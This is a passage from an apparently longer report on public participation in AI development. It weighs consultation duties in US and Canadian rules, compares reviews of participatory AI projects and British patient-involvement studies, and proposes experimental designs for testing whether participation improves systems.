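Critics of mandatory consultation argue that it becomes paperwork. An agency can hold a meeting, file the minutes and carry on, then use the file to defend itself against criticism. Lynne Parker, a White House science official, said that the 2025 memoranda would "remove unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions" (White House, 2025). Parker was talking about AI rules in general, but consultation was one of the requirements that OMB relaxed. The Federation of American Scientists (2026), which supports better use of science in government, found that agencies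 and suppliers struggle with the layers of federal guidance, particularly in working out when to assess risks during a purchase.

Both American memoranda advise agencies to check whether they need OMB's approval before collecting answers from the public, because the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980 restricts such requests.

The objection is strongest against the Canadian standard, because the duty to notify national disability organisations applies to all AI systems, even those with no direct effect on disabled people. If 500 organisations each adopted 40 systems a year, they would send 20,000 notices, or about 80 every working day. Disability organisations often depend on volunteers, as the UN committee points out, and could not read that many. A notice about a model that decides who gets a wheelchair could easily be missed among notices about spelling checkers.

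Supporters of a duty to consult can reply that voluntary consultation can be a formality too. Saint Paul's officials consulted more widely than they had to, yet the agreement shows no sign of what residents said. A duty at least gives people a rule to cite when an organisation leaves them out.

Weakening the consultation duty also saves less paperwork than critics of the duty suggest. Under M-25-21, agencies must still write an impact assessment, obtain an internal review, have an official sign to accept the risk, and report the system to OMB. The Trump administration kept most of the forms but removed the requirement to talk to the people affected, so an agency could now complete the paperwork without consulting them.

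The number of consultations also matters. M-24-10 limited the duty to systems that were a principal basis for significant decisions about people, which would have excluded the spelling checkers. A limit like this would let disability organisations concentrate on the wheelchair model, but it would miss some of the small harms that build up over many minor decisions, which the Canadian committee wanted to catch. A public register of complaints could detect some of these harms without a meeting about every system.

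A duty to give reasons, like the one in the UN committee's comment, makes it harder for an agency to consult people only as a formality. The agency can still answer every objection with a stock sentence. But if it has to say why it rejected a particular request, such as a request to leave unpaid care out of a disability budget, the people who made the request can check the reason against the facts. So can a court with the power to send the decision back, though a lawsuit can also delay a system that would have helped the people waiting for it.

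## What comparisons across many projects show

Amsterdam's welfare model and Allegheny County's screening tool have long public records, which most AI projects lack. Such cases show how consultation can work, but not how often it changes anything. Several research teams have therefore compared dozens of projects. They mostly counted who took part, how and at what stage. None of them compared systems built with participation to similar systems built without it.

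### What participants could decide

In the study that produced their grid of modes and dimensions, Delgado and colleagues searched a large computing library and the main AI conferences for papers about using participatory methods to design AI systems. They found 80, in fields including education, health care and public services. Two of the researchers then coded the papers for what participants could influence.

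| What participants could do | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Help to design the user interface | 80 |
| Meet the team more than once | 18 |
| Give input on the type of model, its variables, its objective or its decision threshold | 8 |
| Help to shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Take part throughout the project | 3 |
| Rule out AI as a solution | 0 |

Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects. In 68, the team collected people's preferences or values through methods such as surveys, interviews and role play, and 57 of those teams did so only once. No project invited participants early on to discuss how the participation itself should work.

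The zero in the last row is partly because the search covered papers about designing AI systems, and a project whose participants persuaded the team not to use AI would seldom lead to one. Saint Paul's data-sharing plan, which residents stopped before anyone had built a model, could not have been in the sample.

Interviews with 12 of the papers' authors help explain why participants decided so little. A researcher in industry had to fit participation to targets set by senior managers. Academics had to publish quickly and find money for their students. In one project, volunteers could not vote 100 times a day on where to send resources, so the team chose some participants to train models to decide instead. This gave those participants more influence over the system's decisions than commenting on its screens would have, as long as the models continued to reflect what they wanted.

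Researchers know less about commercial development. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared what published guidance expects from participation with what companies do. They read 56 documents from 29 organisations outside the private sector, such as the OECD and Amnesty International. Twenty-six organisations recommended participation as a way to shift decision-making power, and 26 as a way to understand the setting in which a system will operate. Fewer hoped it would reveal risks (22), build public understanding and trust (16) or allow outside scrutiny (15).

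The researchers then surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them. Most of the survey questions were about one system that the person had worked on. The most common reason for involving stakeholders, chosen by 58%, was to understand their needs. Only 11% wanted to give the people affected some control.

In the same survey, about 32% of respondents said their system affected people who did not use it, but only 11% involved such people. For the general public, the figures were 28% and 4%. Statistical tests found no sign that teams involved a group more often when they expected the system to affect it. Those tests were weak, since 4% of 130 is only about five respondents, but the gap between how often groups were affected and how often they were involved is large.

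Most involvement came late. The most common methods were prototype and usability testing, and eight of the ten interviewees said outsiders mostly joined in the later stages. None of the ten had set a system's objective together with its users or the people it affected. One interviewee had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group, but management responded only to the possible damage to the company's reputation.

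Ninety-nine of the 130 respondents came from a website that pays people to answer surveys, so the percentages may not hold for the whole industry. The interviewees, who volunteered, seemed more sympathetic to participation than most. Even so, the commercial motive they describe gives companies a reason to listen to their customers. A company that sells an app to blind people has this reason to listen to them, but one that sells a fraud model to a welfare office has it only for the office, not for the claimants.

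### Why the counts disagree

Mushkani's atlas of 131 projects seems to contradict the finding that participants decide little. It classes 39 projects as led by communities, 26 as co-design, 22 as participatory governance and only 6 as public consultation. Participants took part in formulating the problem in 85 projects, whereas Delgado and colleagues found that only 8 of 80 projects let participants shape a system's scope and purpose.

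The rules for including projects explain much of the difference. Mushkani left out projects that only tested a product with users, and required a documented way for participants to influence decisions. Suppose that 80 out of 100 projects ask people about details and 20 share decisions with them. Sharing would look rare in a review of all 100, but normal in a review that required documented influence, because that review would include mostly the 20. The atlas can therefore show what participatory projects look like, but not how common they are.

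The two studies also asked different questions. Mushkani recorded the stage at which people took part, so a workshop held before anything was built counts as early participation even if the system's purpose was not open to change.

The reviews do agree that few projects involve participants in work on the model. In the atlas, participants were involved in model development in 9 of the 131 projects and in training in 16. Delgado and colleagues found that people had any input on the model in 8 of 80 projects. This is probably the most reliable finding in the reviews, because the researchers selected the two sets of projects by very different rules. It matters because choices such as Amsterdam's measure of fairness are made during work on the model.

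Lay people can help to build models, even though they rarely do. Magana Arango and Shilton, in *Frameworks, Methods and Shared Tasks*, describe WeBuildAI, a project in which researchers worked with a food charity on an algorithm that matches donated food with organisations that need it. Participants ranked pairs of options and scored how much each factor should count. For example, they might have had to choose between a food pantry two miles away and a poorer one nine miles away. Enough choices like this show how much farther a person thinks it is worth driving to reach a poorer pantry. Later, participants looked at pictures of the resulting models and picked the one that best matched their beliefs.

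WeBuildAI is one of 95 projects that Magana Arango and Shilton found through Google, Google Scholar and YouTube, in English and Spanish. They stopped searching when new projects no longer added a new region, method or theory, so their collection shows the variety of projects but cannot be used to estimate how common each kind is. Only 57 of the 95 described their methods in enough detail for the researchers to match them to stages of development. Mushkani's atlas draws on a collection that includes all 95, so the two reviews are not independent evidence.

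Reviews also miss projects that leave no record. Magana Arango and Shilton noticed that information about several governments' participatory projects, including Colombia's AI policy website, disappeared after changes of leadership. Mushkani could find an end date for only 29 of the 131 projects. If failed projects disappear from the web sooner than successful ones, the projects that reviewers can still find will look more successful than the field as a whole.

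For *Participatory AI Justice in HCI*, Lupetti, Zaga and Cila (2026) searched leading human-computer interaction venues for projects that aim at social justice. They kept 26 of 202 articles, and 18 of the 26 concentrated on defining the problem. Many offered theories or methods instead of reporting a project, and participants rarely came from community-run organisations.

One exception was in San Diego, where residents had organised to demand a say over "smart" streetlights. Such a group can campaign against a system or refuse to cooperate, which is harder for people whom researchers recruit one by one. Lupetti and colleagues conclude that justice-oriented participation is still more an ambition than a practice. They acknowledge that their search covered only academic articles, so it missed community groups' work that was not published in them.

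### What the reviews count as an outcome

In *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) studied how 37 projects recruited participants and found that many had not properly recorded how they did it. The projects mostly recruited people who would use the system's output or supply its data, usually through organisations. Some of the 37 came from earlier reviews, including the one by Delgado and colleagues.

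They also interviewed five researchers about what happened afterwards. Three said the non-profit organisations they had built algorithms for were no longer using them. Some of the researchers had moved to other universities, and some organisations had changed how they collected data, which made the algorithms obsolete. In another case, a partnership collapsed just before launch, although the organisation's chief executive had been enthusiastic at the start.

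The evidence comes from five people the researchers already knew of, so it cannot show how often this happens. But none of the other reviews covered whether anyone still used the system.

| Review | Material | Nearest thing to an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Delgado and colleagues | 80 papers, 12 interviews | Which decisions participants could influence |
| Kallina and colleagues | 56 guidance documents, 130 survey responses, 10 interviews | Whether company practice could deliver the benefits that guidance promises, in the researchers' judgement |
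| Magana Arango and Shilton | 95 projects | How taking part in each task might build trust, by argument |
| Kim and colleagues | 37 projects, 5 interviews | The relationships that projects built, and whether partners kept using the algorithm |
| Lupetti and colleagues | 26 articles | The ideas, methods and knowledge that projects produced |
| Mushkani | 131 projects | Whether records show a way for participants to influence decisions |

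It is risky to judge an AI system by how much people trust it. Magana Arango and Shilton separate trust, an attitude people have, from trustworthiness, a property of the system. A claimant who enjoyed working with the development team may trust a model that still makes bad predictions. The researchers argue that participation can also make systems more trustworthy, because developers learn what people consider safe and acceptable, but they call the relationship "complex and unproven".

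Other summaries use "outcome" to mean an activity. *The urban right to AI* (2026) lists the outcomes and impact of eight participatory projects. The outcome it gives for WeBuildAI is that the project prototyped a participatory way to design resource allocation, which describes what the team did but not whether more food reached hungry people.

### Patients and health records

Accounts of single projects can show more precisely how participants' knowledge is used in the technical work. Two British health projects recorded this in some detail, and in both, the available data limited what patients could change.

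AI-Multiply uses AI and health records to study people who have several long-term conditions and take many medicines. Thompson, Bartle and colleagues (2025), in *Public and Patient Involvement in Artificial Intelligence and Big Data Healthcare Research*, evaluated its work with a group of public contributors that began with 30 members. They used surveys, feedback forms and the team's log of each session and its effects.

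Early on, the team asked contributors which outcomes an AI system should predict. The contributors suggested quality of life, periods of wellness and independence, while the researchers were interested in outcomes that health systems routinely measure, such as hospital readmission and death. Health records seldom contain the outcomes the contributors suggested. A woman with diabetes and arthritis may care most about whether she will still be able to climb her stairs next year. If records like hers list prescriptions and hospital stays but not whether patients can climb stairs, a model trained on them cannot learn to predict this.

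The conflict was sharpest in the part of the project that used records to imitate clinical trials by comparing patients who happened to receive different treatments. Contributors proposed many questions that the data could not answer. The team then developed a traffic-light system to mark how feasible each suggestion was. This was more honest than silently dropping ideas, but it gave contributors no more influence over the choice of data, which had already ruled out much of what they wanted.

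The public contributors had more effect on how the researchers worked. The data engineers were initially wary of having members of the public at their meetings. The person leading the involvement work chose two experienced contributors, one who knew about AI and one who knew about data, and they took turns attending. The two were later invited to comment on papers, become co-authors and help shape grant applications. Their knowledge probably made this easier, so their experience is weaker evidence of what would happen with patients new to the subject.

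Some contributors could not tell whether anyone had acted on their suggestions, and one asked the team to explain why it had rejected ideas. Some of the surveys had only eight respondents. The evaluation also left out a second group in London, which a charity had recruited from communities that health services often fail to reach. Thompson and colleagues leave open whether involvement improved the research.

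*Patient and public involvement to build trust in artificial intelligence* (Banerjee, Alsop and colleagues, 2022) reports that patients in Cambridge influenced the design of two studies on severe mental illness. The researchers advertised for people who had lived with mental illness or cared for someone who had. Nine applied. Five became full members of an advisory group, and one advised from a distance. The whole group met every six months for two years, with smaller meetings in between about particular projects.

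One study was a patient's idea. Lithium is an effective treatment for bipolar disorder, but long-term use can damage the kidneys, and the patient wanted to know whether stopping it lets them recover. The researchers used hospital records of a few thousand people to estimate how fast kidney function changes during time on and off the drug. Leaving aside differences between patients, the model was:

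kidney function = starting level + (yearly change off lithium × years off) + (yearly change on lithium × years on)

The same patient warned that some people take lithium only for a few days before a blood test, so they appear in the records as having taken it all along. Suppose kidney function falls by 2 points a year on lithium and 1 point a year off it. A man recorded as taking lithium for two years who actually took it for one would lose 3 points instead of 4. The researchers would calculate a fall of 1.5 points a year on lithium and underestimate the harm. They had not thought of this, and they adjusted the analysis for it.

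The first results were inconclusive, so the researchers went back to the group to explain why they needed more data and to ask whether they should apply for it. They have since begun checking the results in a second set of patient records.

In the other study, the researchers chose the question, which was how to predict early death among people with schizophrenia. The study covered 1,706 patients. Discussions with patients led the researchers to build a model whose predictions could be explained. To explain a prediction, the method changes one fact about a patient at a time, such as a diagnosis of heart disease, and shows how much the predicted risk changes. The researchers say the model is not ready for use in medical decisions.

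The warning about lithium tests is the better evidence that participation can improve a system. It concerned a fact that was not apparent from the records, and anyone could check its effect by running the analysis with and without the adjustment. Finding out whether patients trust an explainable model more, or whether doctors make better decisions with it, would take a separate study. Both accounts come from people who ran the involvement work, although Thompson and colleagues had a public contributor as a co-author.

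### The argument over participation-washing

Critics argue that much participation serves the organisers, as Sloane and colleagues warned machine learning researchers early on. Lupetti and colleagues summarise a related argument by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, that companies often use participation to improve products and increase profits, and that an invitation to take part never reaches everyone. People who read poorly, have little time or live on the margins of society are most likely to be left out.

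The critics also argue that even well-meaning developers can give one community little influence over a general-purpose model, because the model has to work for almost every user and country. Lupetti and colleagues cite the term "participatory ceiling" for this limit. The blind people who tested Be My AI faced it because OpenAI had already trained the model.

The reviews support only part of the charge. They show that most projects ask for limited input, but washing also requires a misleading claim. A hospital that asks 12 nurses about the layout of a screen and says so is not washing, but it would be if it presented those meetings as proof that the community approves of the system. Delgado and colleagues coded how much influence people had, not whether each paper exaggerated it, so their counts don't show how common washing is.

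Practitioners reply that a little participation is an improvement. One told Delgado and colleagues, "if you get 80% closer to something, that's a win." This is reasonable for small questions, such as how to word an alert. It is a weaker argument when a small consultation is used to justify a large decision, for example when two hours spent on the colours of a risk score are used to justify applying the score to families.

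Participants can also gain things that a product review would not record. Kim and colleagues interviewed researchers, who said that partner organisations had obtained funding, better data and more credibility with governments. One non-profit chose not to use the algorithm but kept the administrative help that came with the project. These benefits contradict the claim that participation only takes from people, if the partner organisations see them the same way. Kim and colleagues interviewed no community groups, so it is not known whether the organisations would agree.

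Some critics want to give participants enforceable powers. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Producing AI*, propose letting communities veto a system at set points in its development, and paying for costs such as childcare and travel. The proposal draws on four workshops in Montreal with 20 people, of whom nine were mainly researchers, six worked in industry and five were civil society advocates. It has not yet been tested on a real system. *Ensuring patient and public involvement in the transition to AI‐assisted mental health* suggests that patients could own their data collectively, which could give them bargaining power with developers who need it.

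A veto would make participation washing much harder, because the organiser could not go ahead without agreement. But it would matter who held the veto. A committee of well-organised parents could block a system that other parents wanted, and a development team might look for a committee likely to agree.

Mushkani suggests a more modest remedy, asking what a project documented rather than whether it claimed to be participatory. A useful record would name the stage, the participants, the decision that was open, and how their input reached it. An outsider could then see that the hospital's nurses had influenced only the screen.

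### How a study could show that participation works

An organisation that consults people may also have more money, more time or more careful engineers, so its systems might be better for reasons unrelated to consultation. Consultation also adds rounds of testing, which improve most software regardless of who takes part. A convincing study would have to separate these effects from what participants contribute. The classroom trial of Lumilo could not do this, because no class used glasses designed without teachers.

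The strongest design would assign development teams at random. For example, 40 teams with the same data, budget and deadline could each build a tool that tells benefit claimants which documents they still have to send. Twenty teams, chosen by lot, would spend 60 hours working with claimants, while the others would spend the same time on extra testing with software specialists. Other claimants would then use the finished tools without knowing how each team worked, and the study would count how many lose money because a document was missing. Claimants should help choose that measure before the study begins, since the contributors to AI-Multiply cared about different outcomes from the researchers.

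The number of teams matters more than the number of users. If the share of claimants who lose money typically varies by 6 percentage points from team to team, the uncertainty in the difference between the two methods is:

6 × √(2 ÷ number of teams using each method)

With two teams for each method, the standard error of the gap between methods is 6 points, so even a 10-point gap could be luck. With 20 teams for each, it is about 1.9 points, and a gap of more than about 4 points would be unlikely by chance. Testing each tool on 10,000 more claimants would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences in how good the teams are.

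A study could make two copies of one unfinished system, which would cost less than paying 40 teams to build the same thing. One group of engineers would change the first copy in response to what participants said, while another group, which had not met them, would spend the same time improving the second. The study would then give each user one of the copies at random. This could show whether participants' suggestions improved that system, but not whether consultation generally helps. Public agencies could also test rules for using a system by starting consultation in some local offices before others, in random order.

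All of these designs favour building a system. If claimants told a team that they would rather have a person to phone, the team would need permission to spend its budget on that, and the study would have to compare what happened to claimants rather than which software worked best. Without this option, an experiment would leave out the advice to stop, which Amsterdam's Participation Council gave.

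A trial could also find that participation made no difference to the product. That would weaken the argument that consultation is worthwhile because it produces better systems, but not the argument that families have a right to be heard about a score that may lead an investigator to visit them.
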